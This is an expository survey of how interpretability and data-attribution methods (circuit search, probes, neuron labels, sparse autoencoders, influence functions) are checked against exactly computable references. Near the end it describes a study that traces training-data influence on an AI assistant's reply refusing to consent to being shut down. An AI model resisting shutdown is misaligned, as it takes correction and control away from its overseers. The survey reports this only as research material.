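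In June 2026, Yin, Wei and colleagues, in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, tested a method that makes no interventions at all. CircuitLasso records the activations on many prompts and predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components. It uses a form of linear regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and the coefficients that remain become the circuit's connections. The table gives the average number of errors (missing plus extra connections) and the average time over the 16 main models and the indirect object model:

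| Method | Errors per model | Time per model |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear version | 2.84 | about 60 s |

Yin and colleagues describe this as matching EAP-IG's accuracy with a third of the computation. The two methods had exactly the same average error on 11 of the 16 main models.

The accuracy itself is low, though. The 16 main models have 3.3 reference connections on average, so a tool that returned an empty circuit would average 3.3 errors per model. EAP-IG averaged 2.2 errors and CircuitLasso 2.4. EAP-IG missed about half of the reference connections, and CircuitLasso missed 57 percent. On two models, every method in the table made more errors than an empty circuit would.

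A regression on recorded activations could also find false connections, because two components that respond to the same word will rise and fall together even if neither influences the other. This did little harm here, since CircuitLasso added only 0.44 false connections per model, fewer than EAP or EAP-IG, but it could matter more in models that do many things at once. Yin and colleagues also prove the speed advantage only under certain conditions on prompt length, model width and the number of places where the method records activations.

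### Hand-found circuits as the answer key

Before these models existed, researchers scored search tools against circuits that people had worked out by hand in trained language models. Conmy and colleagues did this for three tasks: indirect objects, "greater than" (completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year), and "docstring" (predicting the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function). The reference circuit for indirect objects has 1,041 connections. Conmy and colleagues warned that such references probably include unnecessary connections and omit important ones.

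ACDC's scores also depended heavily on its objective. When it used each task's own measure of success instead of minimizing KL divergence, its score rose from 0.43 to 0.97 on docstring and fell from 0.88 to 0.46 on greater-than.

Gupta and colleagues later checked the reference circuit for indirect object identification by swapping the activations of each component of GPT-2 small, one at a time. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Swapping the first MLP block changed 99.9 percent of the outputs, but this block is not in the reference circuit because the original study did not examine it.

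Miller and colleagues showed that the measured faithfulness of this circuit depends on how one tests it. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. The original study of the indirect object circuit replaced the outputs of heads outside it with averages, and reported that the circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's lead for the right name over the wrong one. Replacing individual connections instead gave substantially higher scores. One version, which Miller and colleagues consider closest to the original hypothesis, had a median score well above 100 percent. Using activations from other prompts instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ablating at every word position.

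The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage calculation. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 2 on both. Averaging the leads first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50 and 200, which average 125 percent. The original study averaged the leads first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the percentages instead.

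They conclude that the ablation is part of the task. The circuit must include the components that detect that a name is needed if ablation replaces activations with zeros, but not if it replaces them with averages over similar prompts or with activations from matched prompts. A search tool can therefore score poorly against a hand-found circuit just because it used a different ablation.

In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues developed statistical hypothesis tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localized in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Circuits built into synthetic models met these ideal criteria, but circuits discovered in trained models met them only partly. This could mean that the discovered circuits contain mistakes or that trained models do not divide neatly into circuits.

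### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Search tools use faithfulness to decide what to keep, so they can go wrong if the score is misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by comparing pairs of circuits that had the same number of components and that the same algorithm had found for the same task. It calculated each circuit's faithfulness (its KL divergence from the full model) on 100 prompts, and measured on 100 other prompts how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for greater-than, a valid year. It counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness did worse on the second test.

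They used four tasks in pretrained language models and ten InterpBench models. The table shows the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked and, in brackets, how many percentage points worse the preferred circuit was on average in those pairs:

| Algorithm | Pretrained models | InterpBench |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 7.2% (0.32) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 2.5% (0.11) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 8.4% (0.34) |
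| Subnetwork Probing for connections | 13.2% (1.96) | 16.2% (0.12) |

Across all four algorithms, the rate was 18.0 percent for the pretrained models and 8.7 percent for InterpBench. An InterpBench score may therefore make faithfulness look more reliable than it is on language models, although the two groups also differ in their tasks and circuit quality. On each InterpBench task, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the full model at least 99.7 percent of the time on average, so many pairs were probably tied, and a tied pair cannot count as misranked.

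Most of the losses are small. Geng and colleagues ran each circuit on the 100 test prompts three times, taking the replacement signals from different prompts each time, so for most of the pretrained tasks one percentage point is three answers out of 300. Some of the misrankings are probably due to chance, but others are too large for that. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping components in and out of the published ones. Faithfulness misranked 2,879 pairs of these circuits on the pretrained tasks, and in 333 of those pairs the circuit it ranked higher was at least five percentage points worse.

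Their explanation is that replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs of the components inside it. A circuit can then score well because it performs well with the replacements rather than because it works like the full model. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from both groups of models. In each pair, the preferred circuit was at least half a point worse, and the error also occurred on the second set of prompts. They then restored the original signals on some connections outside the circuits. This reversed the preference in 96 pairs, and in 60 of them, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of connections was enough.

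The 96 reversals are good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the errors, but they don't provide a better score. The search tried up to 50 random restorations per pair and needed only one that worked on both sets of prompts. It also required knowing in advance which circuit was better. As Geng and colleagues point out, a restored signal may give a circuit information that it could not have computed itself.

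Their yardstick has a related weakness. To see which answers a circuit gives, they also had to replace everything outside it, and they always used signals from other prompts. A circuit that is worse under that kind of replacement might not be worse under another. This matters most for their results with other ablations. The misranking rate on the pretrained tasks rose to 27.6 percent when they calculated faithfulness with averages, and to 41.2 percent with zeros. Part of the increase may arise because the score and the yardstick used different ablations.

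In the same measurements, on nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the full model more often, on average, than the built-in circuit of the same size did. On one task, they agreed 100 percent of the time and the built-in circuit 97.8 percent. The built-in circuit therefore does not maximize agreement with the full model, and a benchmark that scores overlap with it would give lower scores to circuits that reproduce the model's answers better.

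## Probes and neuron labels: tests where the best answer can be calculated

Circuit searches can miss the optimum, but linear probes avoid this problem. A linear probe predicts a variable from a weighted sum of the activations, and its training objective is convex, so every local optimum is also a global one. A standard solver therefore finds the best weights for the recorded activations to within rounding error, even in a model with billions of parameters. Even with the best weights, a probe may predict a variable that the model doesn't use.

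### A formula for the best probe

For a numerical variable, researchers often use ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, write out the solution for each principal component of the activations. (Principal components are directions along which the activations vary independently of one another, in the sense of having no correlation.) With *n* examples, the best weight for a direction is

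*w* = (covariance with the target) / (variance along the direction + λ/*n*)

Suppose the target has a variance of 1. One direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1.8 with the target, and explains 81 percent of the target's variance. A second direction has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, and explains 1 percent. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.45 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second direction. If λ/*n* is 0.1, the weights are 0.44 and 0.01. The two probes are almost at right angles, although each is the exact optimum of its own objective.

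Probes for yes-or-no variables usually use logistic regression, which has no such formula but is also convex.

### Exact beliefs as targets

To test whether a probe finds what a model represents, researchers need a task where they know what the model ought to represent. A hidden Markov process provides one. It moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The best possible predictor assigns a probability to each hidden state (its belief) and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule.

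Suppose there are two states, A and B, each with a prior probability of 0.5. State A emits the symbol "x" with probability 0.8, and state B emits it with probability 0.3. After an "x", the belief in A is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.4 / 0.55 = 0.727

The process then stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1, so the belief in A becomes 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1, or 0.682. Repeating these two steps gives the exact belief after any sequence. A transformer trained to predict the next symbol is not given the states. Researchers can compute the belief for each sequence and check whether a probe can read it from the transformer's activations.

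Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested linear probes on small transformers against beliefs that can be calculated exactly. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief about the current state is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can occur form a fractal. A linear probe on the 64-dimensional residual stream reproduced this fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The error was similar when they fitted the probe on 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe mapped everything to the centre of the triangle.

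In Mess3, as in the two-state example, the belief and the next-symbol probabilities determine each other through a linear formula, so a linear probe can't show whether the model represents the belief or just its own prediction. Shai and colleagues also tried a process that emits two random bits followed by their XOR. It has 36 possible beliefs, and several of them lead to the same prediction. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between the predictions (R² = 0.31). The probe needed the activations of all layers together, because no single layer contained all the distinctions.

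An exact target can also reveal how a model approximates. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied one-layer transformers and found that the activations between the attention block and the MLP block form a different fractal from the exact beliefs. Attention processes all the earlier symbols in parallel, so it cannot update a belief one symbol at a time and instead adds up a separate correction for each symbol. In the two-state example, the exact belief in state A after two x's in a row is 0.851, while adding the correction for each "x" to the prior gives 0.5 + 0.227 + 0.182, or 0.909. After a third "x", the exact belief is 0.905, but the sum is 1.05, which is impossible for a probability. The final activations, after the MLP block, match the exact beliefs closely.

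In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) compared model outputs with exact answers instead of fitting probes. They drew a new hidden Markov process for every sequence so the model could not memorize the answers. The output probabilities of a transformer with 2.7 million parameters were within a KL divergence of 0.00011 of the exact ones. This shows that the network computes the right function, but it doesn't show where the network stores the belief.

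Newer work applies the same test to ordinary language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models of roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters prompts of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov processes. The models had to infer each process from the prompt. Probes on the best layer for each model-process pair decoded the exact beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 on held-out positions. Shuffled and random beliefs gave far lower values.

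A stricter control shows that these figures are partly inflated. Balcells and colleagues also used sequences in which each symbol depended at most on the previous one. For three of the four families of processes, the probes still did surprisingly well at reading beliefs that belong to the full process. Probes usually did better on activations from the real process, and the size of this advantage roughly followed the theory, so the advantage is better evidence than the high R² alone.

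### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe with enough weights can learn a task by itself. To detect this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The model can't have learned these labels, so any success comes from the probe memorizing which word has which label. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 97 percent accuracy but also gets 92 percent on the random labels, its high accuracy is little evidence that the model encodes parts of speech. If it gets only 60 percent on the random labels, memorization is a less likely explanation.

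Shuffling the targets, as in the belief experiments, is a weaker test. It removes every link between input and target, so even a probe that memorizes words would fail to predict the shuffled targets.

Neither control rules out that the information was simply present in the input. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, checked for this with small transformers trained on a process with four hidden states and six symbols. In three versions of the process, the symbols revealed the state to different degrees. X fitted the same kind of ridge probe to the trained network, to an untrained copy with random weights, and to a plain list of the last four symbols. The table gives the KL divergence from the exact beliefs (lower is better):

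| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The trained network's R² of 0.93 in the first version would look impressive without the other columns. But a random network still passes along the recent symbols, and in these processes the belief depends mostly on those symbols. Shai and colleagues had found that the probe's error fell during training, so the problem doesn't affect every process equally.

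Failing this control doesn't prove that the model ignores the state, either. X also replaced an activation in the trained network with the average activation for a chosen state, then compared the output with the exact symbol probabilities for that state. When symbols revealed the state clearly, the replacement reduced the divergence from 0.785 to 0.323, while the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. When symbols barely revealed the state, the right and wrong averages gave nearly the same divergence (0.0223 and 0.0228). So the activations affected the output in a state-dependent way, at least in the easier versions, even though the belief probe's results did not distinguish the trained network from one with random weights.

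### When the best probe has no effect on the model

Emneby and colleagues ran the causal test that the 2024 belief study had left out, using the same pretrained Mess3 network. They fitted probes to all 9,840 sequences of one to eight symbols, weighting each sequence by its exact probability. Because this covered every sequence in that range, there was no sampling error, and the probes could not overfit in the usual sense. They then moved the activations along the directions found by each probe and compared the network's output with the exact prediction for the new belief.

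They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, with people's birth years as the variable. They copied the activation along the probe's direction from one person's name to another's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth followed. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find directions that change the output as intended. The directions DAS finds show what is achievable, but better ones may exist because DAS doesn't guarantee an optimum.

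| Model | Method | Probe error | Error after intervention | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 network | No penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Mess3 network | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Mess3 network | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | – |

The probes with no penalty predicted the variables most accurately, but intervening with them barely changed the output. On Llama-2-7B, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. On the Mess3 network, a single direction held 92 percent of the probe's squared weight, although the variance along it was only about 10^−18 (a standard deviation of about one billionth). The direction may therefore be mostly rounding error. Emneby and colleagues leave open why it correlates with the belief.

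Testing the probe on new data is not a reliable safeguard. It would have helped on Llama-2-7B, where the error of the probe with no penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new names, while the ridge probe's error stayed at about 0.28. But on held-out Mess3 sequences, the probe with no penalty was still more than ten times as accurate as the ridge probe, even though it had no effect on the output.

The ridge results are somewhat biased in ridge's favour, because Emneby and colleagues picked the penalty that gave the lowest error after intervention and reported that same error. Very large penalties made the interventions worse again. The results are still informative, because each candidate probe was fitted only to read the variable, yet one ended up fairly close to the DAS direction. On Llama-2-7B, ridge roughly halved the error but didn't eliminate it, so it found at best part of what the model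 uses.

For their interventions, Balcells and colleagues avoided quiet directions in another way, by fitting the regression in reverse to predict activations from beliefs. For a single variable, this gives the same direction as a ridge probe with an extremely large penalty. They then inserted a different belief at the last ten positions, in the final third of the layers. The models' predictions moved to those implied by the new belief and were about as accurate as normal. Random beliefs did not have this effect. Since the belief includes the next-symbol prediction, that part alone might explain the change. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports similar success with swapped beliefs in transformers trained on interacting agents.

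### Variables that are present but take another route

The choice of penalty doesn't explain every mismatch. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on nested brackets of many types, where each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested and how far apart two of them were in the nesting structure. Removing the directions the probes found for these variables had almost no effect. But blocking attention from the closing position to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

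Further interventions on the queries and keys suggested that depth and distance both help the attention head find the right bracket. Removing random directions did more harm than removing the same number of distance directions, which may mean that the distance probes, too, had picked directions with little variance.

*Represented Is Not Computed* studied transformers that receive a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, and have to give that digit of *N* in base *B*. The textbook method divides *N* by *B*^*D*, rounds down and takes the remainder after dividing by *B*. For the tens digit of 255, this gives 25.5, then 25, then 5. The paper tested whether the output positions collected the quotient from the position of *D*, which seemed plausible because probes could read it from the activations there with an R² of 0.96.

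To find out, the researchers replaced what the output positions read from the position of *D* with values from another prompt. When the two prompts differed only in *N* or only in *B*, their quotients differed, but the replacement never changed the model's answer. When they differed only in *D*, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.8 percent of the time. This route therefore carries *D* and not the quotient. The quotient could travel by another route, although a circuit search found little sign that the three inputs are combined before the output positions. Some of these intermediate values were nearly as easy to decode from untrained networks, so the probes had partly picked up structure that existed before the model learned any arithmetic.

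A component can also matter before a probe can read anything from it. In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the early activations at the objects' positions drove the answer, although probes did poorly there. In the middle layers, a probe read the count from the model's summary token with over 90 percent accuracy, but patching that token had less effect than this accuracy would suggest, probably because attention was still writing new information into it.

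### Optimal labels for neurons

Researchers also describe what a network represents by giving each neuron a label in words. In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas proposed labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT, such as "(cat OR car) AND white". The method needs images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. It scores a label by intersection over union, the number of pixels where the neuron is active and the label applies, divided by the number where at least one of these holds.

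With 1,198 concepts and up to three per label, there are about 15 billion possible labels, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which extends only the few best labels at each length. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly four pixels, all on white tables. "White" and "table" each cover these four pixels and eight others, so each scores 4/12. "Plate" covers two of the four and nothing else, so it scores 2/4. A beam search that keeps one candidate starts with "plate" and finds no second concept that improves the score. It never tries "white AND table", which scores 1, the maximum.

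*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) introduced an algorithm that proves which label scores best. Like branch and bound, it uses limits on the score to discard groups of labels. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels, and concepts P and Q cover 30 and 40 of those pixels. Depending on how much the concepts overlap, "P OR Q" covers between 40 and 70. If it must also cover at least 50 pixels where the neuron is inactive, its score is at most 70/(100 + 50), or 0.47. Once another label has scored 0.5, the algorithm can reject "P OR Q" without processing the images. For pixels with a single concept, the counts are exact and the limits are tight, so the search is much faster when concepts don't overlap.

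The table gives the average time per neuron, in seconds, for 50 neurons of ResNet, an image classifier. Guided beam search uses some of the same limits to skip unpromising labels, and it returns the same labels as the unguided version.

| Image collection | Concepts | Optimal algorithm | Ordinary beam search | Guided beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25, no overlap | 0.08 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
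| ADE20K | 847, no overlap | 91 | 450 | 12 |
| Broden | 1,198, frequent overlap | 5,768 | 5,929 | 123 |

Certifying a label on Broden takes about an hour and a half, roughly as long as the ordinary beam search researchers already used. Certifying can take much longer when a neuron has no clear label, because many poor labels then have similar scores.

On Broden, beam search returned a label other than the certified one for 9 percent of neurons in ResNet, 23 percent in AlexNet and 39 percent in DenseNet. Some of these labels tied with the certified one. For example, "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" scores the same as "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", because no ball pit in the images is in a dining room. Excluding ties, beam search returned a lower-scoring label for roughly 7, 22 and 28 percent of neurons.

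Where the labels differed, beam search's average score was 5 to 6 percent below the optimum: 0.073 versus 0.077 in ResNet, 0.046 versus 0.049 in AlexNet, and 0.039 versus 0.041 in DenseNet. A small gain in score can change the label's meaning, as when "(table OR sink) AND white" (0.036) became "(white AND table) OR sink" (0.040).

The low optimal scores are the bigger problem. For these neurons, the area shared by the neuron and its best label is less than a tenth of the area they cover together, and La Rosa and Gilpin note that researchers consider a neuron uninterpretable if its score is below 0.04. A better search can't raise these scores, because the certificate proves that no label of the permitted form scores higher, though longer labels or different concepts might. The score also measures only where a neuron is active, so even a perfect label would not show how the rest of the network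 uses the neuron's output.

### Sparse autoencoders on synthetic data

Sparse autoencoders look for concepts without labels by describing each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can test them on synthetic activations made by adding known directions, called features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some far more common than others. Four designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, mostly the common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43 percent. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and measured how well each dictionary entry detected its closest true feature. The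 best design had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for probes trained on the true labels. The autoencoders had only 4,096 entries, on the assumption that real models also have more features than any dictionary. The design that reconstructed the activations best was poor at detecting features, so reconstruction error is a bad substitute for comparison with the true features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect incomplete recovery unless very few features are active at once. All of these tests build the data from linear directions, as the autoencoders assume, and real activations may not have this structure.

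## Training-data attribution: influence estimates against retraining

The exact effect of a training example is the change in the model's output after retraining without that example, which is called leave-one-out retraining. The output is usually the loss on a test example, which is higher when the prediction is worse. If removing the training example raises the loss, the example was helping. The same definition covers groups of examples. Measuring the effect of each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, individually would take 50,000 retrainings.

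### The influence-function estimate

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used influence functions to estimate this change. The derivation has five steps:

1. The trained parameters minimize the average loss over *n* examples, so the gradient of the average loss is zero.
2. Give example *z* a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum, the gradient of the average loss plus ε times the gradient of *z*'s own loss is zero.
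3. Near the old minimum, the gradient of the average loss is roughly *H*Δ, where Δ is the change in the parameters and *H* is the curvature (the matrix of second derivatives). If *g*(*z*) is the gradient of *z*'s loss, then *H*Δ + ε*g*(*z*) = 0, so Δ = −ε*H*⁻¹*g*(*z*).
4. Removing *z* corresponds to ε = −1/*n*, which gives Δ = *H*⁻¹*g*(*z*)/*n*.
5. Multiplying by the gradient of the test example's loss, *g*(*t*), gives the estimated change in that loss: *g*(*t*) · *H*⁻¹*g*(*z*)/*n*.

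The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, so there is only one minimum. It also treats removing a whole example as a very small change. For a network with a million parameters, *H* has a trillion entries, so tools approximate the product *H*⁻¹*g* without writing out *H*.

The average of a few numbers is a model with one parameter, which makes the estimate easy to check by hand. Take the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and let the loss be half the squared distance from the parameter. The best parameter is the mean, 4, and the curvature is 1. For the point 10, the gradient is 4 − 10, or −6, so the estimated change in the mean is −6/5, or −1.2. The true change is −1.5, because the mean of the other four points is 2.5. The last two columns show the change in loss for a test point at 5:

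| Point removed | True change in mean | Estimate | True change in test loss | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.38 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −1.20 | 2.63 | 1.20 |

The estimates for the mean are all 20 percent too small, but their correlation with the true changes is exactly 1. The error arises because removing a point also removes its share of the curvature, and the formula leaves out this effect. With 1,000 points the error would be 0.1 percent. For the test loss, the estimate for the outlier is less than half the true value, but the estimates still rank the five points correctly.

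### From small models to deep networks

Koh and Liang first tested the method on logistic regression, which meets its assumptions. Their model had 7,840 parameters and classified handwritten digits from MNIST. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified test image, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. They then tried a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, whose loss was not convex and whose training had not converged. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was still 0.86. To save time, they retrained this network from its existing weights instead of from scratch.

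Larger networks did worse. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared estimates with retraining for a range of image classifiers. The smallest had about 2,600 parameters and LeNet had 44,000. These are the correlations for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes the loss behave more like a convex one:

| Network | MNIST, test image with highest loss | MNIST, test image with median loss | CIFAR-10, test image with highest loss |
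|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.95 | 0.92 | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Each correlation is based on one test image and the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on it, so small differences mean little. In a separate test on the small CNN, the correlations dropped considerably for training images with lower estimated influence.

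Basu and colleagues also trained networks on Iris, a tiny data set of flower measurements, so they could compute the curvature matrix exactly. For a network with one hidden layer of five neurons, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Increasing the width from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Approximating the curvature instead of computing it exactly made little difference, so most of the error came from the formula itself.

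The largest test used a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters and the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet. The correlations were below 0.15 for both test images, but here the reference values were also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more passes through the full training set, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of one image in 1.2 million. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the cause of the poor results still unclear and re-examined the validation procedures.

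### What influence functions approximate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining to five sources. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum, while the influence formula describes a small move away from the existing one. Most tools add a constant to the curvature so that they can invert it, which has the same effect as penalizing any move away from the trained weights. Training usually stops before the minimum, so retraining also measures the effect of training for longer. The other two sources are the straight-line approximation and the approximate inversion of *H*, which were at least ten times smaller than the first three in most of the networks tested.

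Bae and colleagues therefore proposed a different reference, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the trained model and raises the loss on the removed example, while penalizing changes to the weights and to the predictions on the training data. In the example of the mean, if a tool adds a constant of 1 to the curvature, its estimate for removing the point 10 halves to −0.6. This estimate differs by 10 percent from the PBRF value of −0.67 and by 60 percent from the retraining value of −1.5.

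They found the same pattern in networks trained on MNIST. The table shows the correlation between influence estimates and each reference:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

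They deleted only 20 examples per network. In a sample that small, unrelated quantities often have correlations of 0.2 or more in either direction, but the contrast with the last column is still clear.

Influence estimates therefore agree poorly with retraining mostly because they approximate a different quantity, the PBRF. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. But it was designed around the approximations in influence functions, so a high score against it doesn't show that deleting a training example and retraining would have the predicted effect.

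### Influence functions for a model with 52 billion parameters

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature of each layer using much smaller matrices. Retraining would have taken too much compute, so they used the PBRF as the reference for small networks and for the 810-million-parameter model. Even for that model, they could only approximate the PBRF. EK-FAC's estimates correlated with the PBRF about as well as those from LiSSA, a much slower standard method, and better than a simple comparison of gradients did.

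The check stopped at 810 million parameters, and the most influential training sequences changed a lot with model size. One query was an AI assistant's reply refusing to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top sequences mostly shared short phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", and had little to do with its meaning. For the largest, the top sequence was a scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. That match looks more sensible, but it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. Grosse and colleagues also left open how well the PBRF captures what happens in training, and they expected influence functions to miss some of it, such as the formation of complex circuits.

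### Random variation between training runs

Leave-one-out retraining would not give a single exact answer even with unlimited computing power, because training usually starts from random weights and processes the data in random order. Two runs on the same data therefore produce different models. Suppose removing an example raises the loss by 0.001 on average, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Measuring the effect with a standard error of half its size would take 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it.

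One remedy is to remove many examples at once, which has a larger effect. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) does this in four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, often half of it.
2. Train a model on each subset, preferably several times, and average its output on a test example.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the tool's scores for the examples in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between predictions and outputs, and average it over many test examples.

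Adding up scores can't capture every joint effect. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which the output is 1 if the subset contains group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4, and 0 otherwise. Among subsets of two groups, {1, 3} gives 1 and {1, 2} gives 0, so group 3 needs a higher score than group 2. But {2, 4} gives 1 and {3, 4} gives 0, which requires the opposite, so no set of individual scores can rank these subsets correctly. Leave-one-out retraining also fails here, because removing any one group from the full data leaves the output at 1.

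Noise in the retrained models also lowers the LDS. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the relationship for ordinary correlations as

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*)

Here *R* is the number of training runs per subset, and λ is the variance between runs divided by the variance between subsets. They estimated λ from 8,000 to 12,000 retrained models per data set. With these values, the formula gives the highest correlation that a perfect tool could get:

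| Model and data | λ | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT, QNLI (questions and answers) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| GPT-2 small, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

A score of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 could be nearly perfect or fairly poor, depending on the number of retraining runs per subset. Vary and colleagues use as few as two runs per subset to estimate the noise and correct for it. Their correction reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

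On GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), EK-FAC scored 0.464 with five runs per subset, even with its estimates averaged over ten models. A perfect tool could have scored about 0.96, so noise explains little of the shortfall.

### Differentiating through the training run

The other remedy is to fix the starting weights and the order of the data. Retraining on a given subset then always produces the same model, so the exact effect of a deletion can be found by retraining. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) introduced a method for this setting that computes the exact derivative of the final loss with respect to each training example's weight. The method works backward through the training updates, calculates how the weight given to each example at each update affected the final loss, and adds up these contributions. It does not require a convex loss or a converged model.

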